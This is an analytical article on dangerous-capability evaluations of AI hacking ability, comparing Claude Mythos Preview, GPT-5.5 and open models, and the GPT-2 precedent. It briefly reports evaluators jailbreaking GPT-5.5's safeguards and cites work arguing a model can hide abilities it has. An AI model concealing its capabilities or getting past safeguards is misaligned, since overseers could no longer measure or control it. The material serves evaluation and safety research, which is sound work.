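# Why dangerous capability findings attach to named AI models rather than capability levels

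## Models, capability levels and capability findings

Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A capability finding is a reported result that a system has such an ability. It usually names one model, most often a developer's flagship (its most capable announced model at the time), and any restriction that follows usually names the same model. Other models, including cheaper ones, older ones and ones that anybody can download, may have some of the same abilities.

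On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Its other models stayed online. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government was worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and the demonstration Anthropic reviewed had found a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic added that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass, and that the ability demonstrated was widely available, for instance from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The order did not cover GPT-5.5. Anthropic had an interest in making these claims, but if they are correct, the order applied to named models when it could have applied to every model with the ability in question.

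### What a finding can be about

"The model" is a loose term, but a language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), and some laws impose extra duties when it exceeds a set amount, such as 10^25 FLOP. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and gives customers access through a service that it can monitor, change or switch off. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the think tank CFG, points out that nobody can contain such a model after its release. Others can also retrain it to get past the protections it came with.

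Several versions of a model's weights, called checkpoints, are saved during development and can share one public name. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reports that a newer Mythos checkpoint finished a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for an earlier one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes part of the public disagreement over whether Mythos beat GPT-5.5 to people discussing different checkpoints.

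Customers use a product that combines a model's weights with safeguards, which are measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harmful tasks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes developers layering these safeguards, with some built in during training, some added at deployment and some applied through monitoring afterwards. A jailbreak is an input that gets past them. Testing the product and testing the weights can give very different results. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models on chemical, biological and hacking risks, lists the providers' silent filtering of requests as its main limitation, because a single score mixes the filter's behaviour with the model's own. A better filter raises the safety score without changing the model's underlying ability. AISI wants to know the most a model can do, so it runs its hacking tests with the providers' classifiers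 (programs that detect and block harmful requests) switched off. Its results therefore describe a configuration that ordinary customers cannot get.

A result can also depend on the harness, which is the software, tools and instructions around a model that let it act on a task. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) measured how large this effect can be. They wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted security flaws and tested a very small open-weight model, with 1.2 billion parameters, on it. Inside a pipeline that also had pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors, the system found all nine flaws in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the hand-made parts, the same model pointed to two of the nine faulty lines and could not trigger any of the flaws. The researchers acknowledge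 that they had tuned the pipeline against those same flaws, so the perfect score means little by itself. But the drop from nine to zero shows how much the result depended on the harness, and it would have been false to report that "a 1.2-billion-parameter model found nine flaws".

Results from one tiny model and one toy program are weak evidence about harnesses in general. But Riegler and colleagues also cite work on a much stronger model, whose success rate on 89 computer tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness.

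A capability level is a stated degree of ability at a class of tasks, defined without reference to any particular model. AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would typically need, from under a year for an apprentice-level task to ten years or more for an expert-level one. Several models might reach a level such as "solves half of the expert-level tasks", or none might. Showing that two models are at the same level requires testing both on each task, because a model can match another at one task and fail at the next.

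### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

An evaluator chooses a set of tasks, gives the model a harness, decides how many attempts it gets and how long each may run, and counts successes. Each of these choices affects the count.

Most hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, a format borrowed from human competitions. The evaluator hides a short string of text, the flag, in a system with a deliberate weakness, and the model passes if it exploits the weakness to read the flag. These tasks test skills one at a time. A real intrusion involves dozens of steps across many machines, so evaluators also build cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where the model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish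 it. Evaluators can report how often a model finishes a range or how many steps it completes on average, since a model that never finishes may still complete most of the steps.

Vulnerability discovery and exploit development are different skills. Vulnerability discovery is finding a security weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets too much data spill into the neighbouring memory. Exploit development is turning a known weakness into a working attack, for example by working out exactly which data to send so that the spill runs the attacker's commands. Epoch AI notes that an attacker needs both skills and that most benchmarks measure exploit development. In several of them, the model starts with a description of the flaw. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which Fort wrote for the security company AISLE, divides the work into five tasks: scanning a large codebase for suspicious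 places, spotting the flaw in a given piece of code, telling real flaws from false alarms, writing the repair, and building the attack. AISLE sells a system that does much of this with a mix of models, so it has a stake in the claim that no single model matters most. The division is still useful, because "good at hacking" could refer to any of these tasks, and a finding about one doesn't apply to the rest.

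Attempts matter because the same model, given the same task twice, may succeed once and fail once. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, reports high variance from run to run. Some evaluators publish the average success rate of a single attempt, written pass@1. Others publish pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

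pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

so a model that succeeds one time in five scores 20% on pass@1 and 83% on pass@8. Both figures are honest. Among the benchmarks that Epoch AI compiled, AISI's use pass@1, one of Anthropic's uses pass@8 and one of OpenAI's uses pass@12, which is reason enough not to set their percentages side by side. (An attacker who can retry unnoticed cares about pass@k. One whom a failed attempt would expose cares about pass@1.)

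Evaluators usually limit the length of an attempt with a budget of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. AISI has used caps from 2.5 million tokens on capture-the-flag tasks to 100 million on ranges. The rest of the evaluator's work is called elicitation, which means trying to get the model's best performance through better instructions, better tools, or ways of summarising earlier work so that the model can keep track of a long attempt.

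### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model has the ability to do it, but a failure is inconclusive because the model may lack the ability, or it may have run out of budget, been tested with a poor harness, or failed by chance.

A model's token budget has a large and well-documented effect on its test results. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the institute and the testing company Irregular gave models far bigger budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. The last few points were therefore expensive, though a run at 50 million tokens still cost only about $10 on average. The effect was starkest in AISI's *More compute, more capability*,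 where no model finished "The Last Ones" on a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every run at 10 million would have correctly reported that no model could complete the attack in that test, but readers would very likely have concluded that no model could complete it at all.

Newer models gain more from a large inference budget than older ones do, so a fixed cap hides more of their ability. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing model generations at the same budgets, across a wide range, and reporting a curve instead of a single score. A larger budget doesn't help on every task. On a benchmark of health questions, AISI saw every model's score level off within the usual budget. A cap is more likely to understate hacking ability, because a model can test whether its exploit runs and try again if it fails.

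Elicitation has no natural end point, because someone with a better harness or a better understanding of the model may later elicit more ability from it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI testing, states that a claim about a model's capability is only a claim about a testing configuration unless it describes how the testers elicited the ability. Both points assume that the model is trying to perform well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that a model can behave exactly like one that lacks an ability, so behaviour alone sets no upper limit on what a model can do unless the model cooperates.

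The lower bound, however, holds only for the tested system, including its harness, on the tested tasks, and only if the scoring is sound. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' scoring code read the answers from comments in the program and reported a perfect result. Success on a cyber range also doesn't guarantee success against a real target. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* warns that its ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and that AISI cannot say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

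A good score for one model is evidence that it has the ability, but a poor score for another model, tested on a smaller budget or in a cruder harness, is only weak evidence that the second model lacks it. A missing score is not evidence either way.

### GPT-2, the early precedent

The first well-known attempt to hold back a named language model as dangerous involved GPT-2, which is weak by today's standards. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had 1.5 billion parameters and could write a page of coherent text. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam and to impersonate others, so it released a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It wrote that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit who did so first and to gain time for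 discussion. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no earlier experience with language models, published a copy of the full-size model for anyone to download. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and reported perplexities similar to the original's on most datasets. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.) They also had to rebuild the training data, and their version became a standard resource in the field.

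Connor Leahy, another student, at the Technical University of Munich, trained a copy of GPT-2 of the same size on at least as much hardware. The size and hardware suggested that the copy was equivalent to GPT-2, and Leahy at first thought it was, but proper measurement showed that it was much worse. On three standard texts, GPT-2 had perplexities of 18.67, 8.63 and 36.51, where lower is better. Leahy's *Addendum* gives 43.79, 109.47 and 202.29 for the copy. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the small version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already released, and did not publish it.

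OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after announcing it. By then others had released larger models, and OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had also measured how much the withheld version added to what was already public, which developers in later cases often have not done. Readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version half its size. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the episode, concluded that secrecy could no longer work because motivated people could replicate the results.

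People disagreed at the time about whether the delay had done any good. Cohen said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but might be valuable as a precedent.

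The same disagreement appears in the cases of 2026, but over network attacks instead of fake news. One question is why findings and restrictions attach to a named model when the worry is about an ability that several models may share. The other is whether this weakens oversight. It would if tests and restrictions were concentrated on one model while an equally capable one went unwatched, but not if the named model really was ahead and the time gained was worthwhile.

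## Claude Mythos Preview and the measurement of its hacking ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the same day that it had no plans to release the model to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted programme, said that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It said Mythos had already found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws unknown to a program's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security.

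The technical evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. When the researchers asked it to turn these flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, Mythos succeeded 181 times and got partway another 29 times. The test left out the browser's sandbox, which confines the damage a malicious page can do, so these exploits alone wouldn't take over an ordinary user's computer.

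In another test, the models attacked about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, once each. The researchers graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 150 to 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a few at tiers 3 and 4, and it reached tier 5 on ten programs.

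Outsiders could check little of this in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. It published cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, of its reports for some flaws, which will later let anyone confirm that it had those reports at the time. Anthropic also extrapolated its claim of thousands of serious flaws from 198 reports that hired experts had reviewed by hand. The experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

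Project Glasswing gave Mythos to 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The project was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before other models caught up. Anthropic expected a rival to need 6 to 18 months to do so, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

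### Two checkpoints under one name

AISI published the first independent test of Mythos in April. On its expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens. It was the first model to finish the cyber range "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the range's 32 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos failed on AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

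OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks after the Mythos announcement. In AISI's results of 30 April, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos scored 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts. Axios called GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting bugs.

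The comparison changed two weeks later, when AISI reported that the newer Mythos checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" twice as often. It also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder now reported that a new Claude Mythos was the first model to clear all of AISI's attack simulations.

Both stories were about "Mythos Preview". Epoch AI explains that the earlier results came from an internal checkpoint, while the organisations in Project Glasswing had the stronger version from 7 April. So until 13 May, AISI's published scores for Mythos described a weaker model than the one Anthropic was restricting. People who said that GPT-5.5 was its equal had good evidence, but it was about the earlier checkpoint, which Glasswing's members weren't using. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported AISI's news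 that Mythos had improved, but still said that outside testing suggested a version of GPT-5.5 was "just as powerful".

The table below lists AISI's results in order of publication. The pre-release figures for GPT-5.5 come from its system card, the document OpenAI published with the model to describe its tests and safeguards.

| Published in 2026 | Model | Expert tasks | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
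|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 73% | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| April (system card) | GPT-5.5, before release | 66.7% | 1 of 10 | Not solved |
| 30 April | GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| 13 May | GPT-5.5 | Not given | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| 13 May | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together, whichever checkpoint one uses. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. GPT-5.5's score rose from one to two to three in ten over three successive reports, and chance could easily produce a gap of two successes. Even Mythos's rise from three to six could be luck. The "Cooling Tower" result is better evidence that the newer checkpoint is stronger, because that checkpoint finished the range three times and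 no other model had finished it.

### Epoch AI's combined index

In June 2026, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into a single index. Pooling the benchmarks reduces the influence of any one of them.

Epoch first adjusted some of the scores, because full marks are impossible on certain benchmarks. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether models can exploit 898 real flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60–70% of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score.

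It then put the benchmarks on a common scale, using a modified version of its general index of AI capabilities. That index gives every model an ability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and looks for the values that best reproduce the observed scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Since a model's ability, C, stays the same across benchmarks, the method can compare two models tested on different sets of benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those sets.

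Finally, Epoch drew a straight line through the progress since early 2025 and estimated how far ahead of that line each new model was. The April version of Mythos was about 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Based on the central estimates, and adjusting for the two weeks between the models, Mythos led GPT-5.5 by about three and a half months of progress at the trend's pace. That is shorter than the 6 to 18 months Anthropic had expected, but the intervals are wide enough that the lead could be much smaller or larger.

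The formula also shows how a saturated benchmark, one on which models already score close to the maximum, hides differences. Suppose the slope is 1 and one model is one unit more able than another. On a benchmark whose difficulty matches the weaker model's ability, they would score 50% and 73%. On a benchmark three units easier, they would score 95% and 98%, and a few faulty questions could erase the gap.

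In the spring, AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five, even under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. With the cap removed, GPT-5.5 solved the sixth every time too. According to Epoch, many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models were close to their ceilings, and the gap between them became visible on newer, harder ones such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench.

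Mythos doesn't have a large lead on every hard test. On CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios from Irregular, Mythos completed 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.5 completed 26%. Neither score is near the maximum, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch that the companies' figures are comparable. Much of the 7-month lead comes from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on financial programs. A different selection of benchmarks would probably have given a different lead.

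### Writing exploits and finding flaws

Epoch concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploit development, but that its practical advantage in vulnerability discovery was unclear. Anthropic's own experiments also suggest a larger gain in exploit development. Opus 4.6 almost never wrote a working Firefox exploit, while Mythos did so routinely, producing about 90 times as many. In the test on open-source projects, a minor crash mostly shows that the model has found something wrong. Mythos caused a little over twice as many of these low-tier crashes as Opus 4.6, which is a substantial but much smaller gain.

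No unsaturated public benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code, so Epoch looked at how many flaws organisations had recorded. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of high-severity and critical flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. The rise coincides with the release of Mythos.

It also coincides with much new spending. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort. Organisations that search far more code will record more flaws even if the new model is no better at searching than the old one. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run an older model over the same code with the same budget. There is reason to think an older model would have done well. Carlini and colleagues found serious flaws with Opus 4.6 almost everywhere they looked, and AISLE says that even some small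 open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offers a harder test. Its maintainers had already used several AI scanners, which had led to between two and three hundred fixes over the previous eight to ten months. A Mythos scan in May then reported five vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

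Epoch AI reads this as a sign that earlier AI tools had found everything in curl that Mythos could have found, which seems too strong. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and the rest low, including one that had been in the code since 2001. Both the earlier tools and the Mythos scan had missed these. Stenberg hadn't run the scan himself, and a single scan with one harness only gives a lower bound on what the model can find. The curl result is good evidence against the idea that Mythos finds far more than other tools whenever it scans a program, but it doesn't settle how they compare when people use each one well.

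Early users disagreed about the model's strengths. XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, found Mythos extremely powerful at auditing source code but less so at validating exploits, according to Axios. This is nearly the opposite of Epoch's conclusion. The security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but it had used both companies' models. About 30% of the reports across its products were false alarms. Epoch, by contrast, considers a low rate of false alarms one of Mythos's main advantages, because a model that can write an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real.

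Some of the gain may be that users need less skill. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a vulnerability researcher with early access says that Mythos finds more with a weaker prompt, whereas earlier models needed longer, more detailed instructions. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. A benchmark would miss much of this difference if experts supplied every model with a good harness.

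### How OpenAI released GPT-5.5

OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT and Codex users at launch, with access for other companies' software to follow. It restricted what the model would do for most people instead of who could use it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is out with expanded cybersecurity safeguards* (2026) quotes the company as calling the model's safeguards its strongest to date. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out three levels of access. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards, vetted defenders get fewer refusals, and a smaller group doing jobs such as authorised break-in tests gets GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

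This approach depends on effective safeguards. The Decoder reports that AISI's testers needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its protections, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

OpenAI thought GPT-5.5 was safe to release because it classed the model's hacking ability as "High" but below "Critical", a level that includes building working zero-day exploits for many well-protected real systems without human help. To check, OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 for days at a time against widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. The model found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. Anthropic reported that Mythos had chained four flaws into an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox. The companies used different targets and harnesses,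 so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits Epoch's finding that Mythos was better at writing exploits. The stricter treatment of Mythos therefore had some basis in ability, even though the AISI scores available in April hardly showed it.

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of major banks to warn them about it and possible similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The Bank of Canada held its own meeting that Friday. By early May, the White House had reportedly urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access, while OpenAI was helping federal agencies and allied governments sign up for its less restricted models. Some commentators took the quiet release of GPT-5.5 as a sign that Anthropic had been too cautious, and The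 Decoder suggested that Anthropic might simply have been short of computing power.

Anthropic's arrangement later became more like OpenAI's. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded its vetting programme for security professionals to three tiers of access and moved Glasswing's members into one of them. Each tier covers several of the company's most capable models, including future ones.

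## Small and open models tested on the vulnerabilities Mythos found

Within two days of the Mythos announcement, AISLE published an experiment that sceptics later cited widely. Stanislav Fort, the company's founder and chief scientist, tested small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, on two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Fort reported that they recovered much of the same analysis. How much we can infer about Mythos from this result depends on what the models had to do.

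### AISLE's experiment

One of the two flaws had been in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, for 17 years. The code that serves files over a network copied data into a fixed-size space without checking that the data would fit. This error, called a buffer overflow, is one of the most familiar kinds of flaw. The second flaw, the 27-year-old OpenBSD one from Anthropic's announcement, is much subtler. The code compares packet numbers that eventually wrap around to zero, and in rare cases the comparisons contradict each other and the system crashes.

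AISLE cut out the function (a self-contained block of code) that contained the flaw, pasted it into a prompt and asked for an assessment, so no model had to search an operating system. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything. AISLE also gave the models hints. In the FreeBSD prompt, it explained that the function handles data from the network and that the sender controls the length. In the OpenBSD prompt, it suggested thinking about how the comparisons behave when the numbers wrap around, which is a large part of the answer.

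Eight models took both tests. "Small" is a loose description of some of them, since DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Two were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b, which use only 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion of their parameters, respectively, for each token.

All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including GPT-OSS-20b, which costs $0.11 per million tokens. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole OpenBSD flaw, and it proposed essentially the same repair that OpenBSD's developers had made. AISLE also tested whether models could recognise harmless code. One sample was a short Java program that seems to put a user's input into a database query but discards it. The other, which AISLE added on 9 April, was the repaired FreeBSD function.

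| Model | OpenBSD flaw (AISLE's grade) | Harmless Java code judged safe | Repaired FreeBSD code judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | A+ | No | 3 of 3 runs |
| Kimi K2 | A− | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | B+ | No | 0 of 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | B− | 4 of 4 runs | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | C+ | No | Not tested |
| GPT-OSS-20b | C | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | D | No | 1 of 3 |
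| Qwen3 32B | F | 3 of 4 runs | 2 of 3 |

Fort calls this pattern "jagged", meaning that ability doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price, so the best model at one task may be poor at another. GPT-OSS-120b did best on the OpenBSD flaw but failed on the Java program, which a smaller model in the same family analyzed correctly. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but classified the OpenBSD code as robust.

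Each column of the table rests on one piece of code, though, and some entries rest on one run. With only one test per column, the rankings would differ between columns even if one model were the best overall. Fort's most striking claim, that small open models beat most of the leading labs' models on the Java program, is also weaker than it sounds. AISLE first ran that test in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best public model when Fort wrote, passes it. In the main text, every Anthropic model up to Opus 4.5 fails, but the appendix lists two of them as borderline passes.

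Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), published in August, provides better evidence that ability is uneven. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested models on four codebases in which human reviewers had confirmed 144 flaws of a single type, which lets a user of a web application open somebody else's records by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of them, or 13.9%, and ranked 15th of 17 configurations. The open-weight models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 found 16.0% and 24.4%, and Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%.

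The gap between Mythos and GLM 5.2 is about three flaws and could easily be luck. The gap between Mythos and Opus 5 is too large to be luck, but the models may not be the cause. Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many types of flaw at once, and scored its answers by a different method. The harness matters a lot on this benchmark, where the share of flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found varied 6.5-fold across three harnesses. The ranking therefore shows that Mythos inside that product is not the best tool for every kind of flaw, but it is poor evidence about the model by itself.

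### False alarms and the base rate

A program that called every piece of code flawed would also have scored eight out of eight on the FreeBSD test. Soon after AISLE's post appeared, a reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a very fair test and ran six models three times each on both versions. The models flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired one in 12 of 18. A seventh model, Gemma 4, also flagged the repaired code in its only run, bringing the total to 13 of 19. The most common reason given was that the length could be negative and so pass the new check, which is impossible in that code.

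GPT-OSS-120b had no misses and no false alarms, but three runs are too few to establish that its false alarm rate is low. A model that raised a false alarm in 60% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of raising none in three.

Suppose somebody scans N fragments of code, of which k are flawed, with a model that flags flawed fragments at rate d and harmless ones at rate f. The share of alarms that are real is

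d·k / (d·k + f·(N − k))

Of 10,000 fragments, suppose one is flawed. At AISLE's measured rates of detection (d = 1) and false alarms (f = 12/18), the model raises one real alarm and 9,999 × 2/3 = 6,666 false ones. At ten minutes each, checking them would take one person more than six months of full-time work. A false-alarm rate of 1% would still produce 100 false alarms for the one real flaw. For the model to raise only one false alarm, the rate would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

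The true rate on ordinary code is surely well below two-thirds. The repaired function differs from the flawed one by a single check, so it is about as confusing as harmless code can be, and Fort thinks the prompt probably nudged the models towards finding something. The calculation shows why a perfect detection rate means so little when almost all code is harmless, and why anyone using such a model needs a good way to filter out its mistakes. It doesn't forecast what a scan would produce.

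### Scanning whole files

The obvious objection to the experiment was that AISLE had already done the hard part by isolating the code. A week later, Fort responded in *System Over Model* with nano-analyzer, a free scanner of about 1,700 lines that checks a codebase file by file. For each file, the scanner has a cheap model write a short security briefing, then sends a second request to look for flaws and further requests to challenge each finding. It discards the findings that don't survive.

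AISLE gave the scanner the whole 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed every time on the repaired function alone, passed all three runs inside the scanner. That is a large improvement without any change to the model, although the score does not count false reports of other flaws in the same file.

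AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model, to scan the kernel of the FreeBSD operating system, which has about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings survived the automatic filter. AISLE reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. AISLE sent another, a memory error about 26 years old, to FreeBSD's security team. All of this, including the benchmarking, cost under $100.

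The scanner discovered flaws using a very cheap model, and nobody told it where to look. But security experts had written the prompts for this kind of bug, and people with better tools sorted the results. Fort didn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw again, and expected it to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had found.

An independent rerun, *System Over Model, Tested*, used the scanner with two open-weight models on about 50 FreeBSD files. At first, both models seemed to miss the flaw. Gemma 4 had described a length check that the code doesn't contain. GPT-OSS-20b had spotted the flaw, but the filter dropped it after a split vote. On repeated runs, Gemma 4 caught the flaw 17 times out of 17, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived the filter 11 times out of 14. Of the 30 findings approved in Gemma 4's first run, 29 were false alarms, and the one real defect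 wasn't the flaw the tester was looking for. Having the same model check whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 findings to five.

### Harder searches

Semgrep gave models less help in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It ran five models eight times each on the same two flaws, with a plain instruction to find the vulnerability. Three were closed-weight (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), and Semgrep classes the other two (DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) as open-source. In one version of the test, the models saw the whole file, and in the other they saw only the function with the flaw.

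Given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in 3 of 80 runs. GPT-5.4 did so twice for FreeBSD and Qwen 3.6-plus once for OpenBSD. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of eight runs, but after settling on a different flaw. The models did far better when given only the function. The three closed-weight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven of eight runs. On OpenBSD, most models explained part of the flaw but rarely all of it, and Gemini failed in all eight runs. DeepSeek R1 once described the flaw correctly and then concluded that the code was safe.

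David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, tested six flaws linked to Mythos, including these two. Each model received the right file and tools for reading and searching it, and had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude Opus model in 1 and the open-weight Kimi K2 in none. The models usually failed by settling too early on a different but plausible flaw in the same file. Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw when AISLE showed it the function, but missed it here in all three attempts.

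Two of the models David and Gervais tested are older than they appear. The Kimi K2 version dates from July 2025. They call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier in their methods is dated May 2025 and appears to belong to the much older Opus 4. Their results for these two models are weak evidence of what the best models of 2026 can do.

Across the experiments, the results depended strongly on what the models received. The experiments used different models and scoring rules, so only large differences in their results mean much.

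| Experiment | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw recognised | OpenBSD flaw fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
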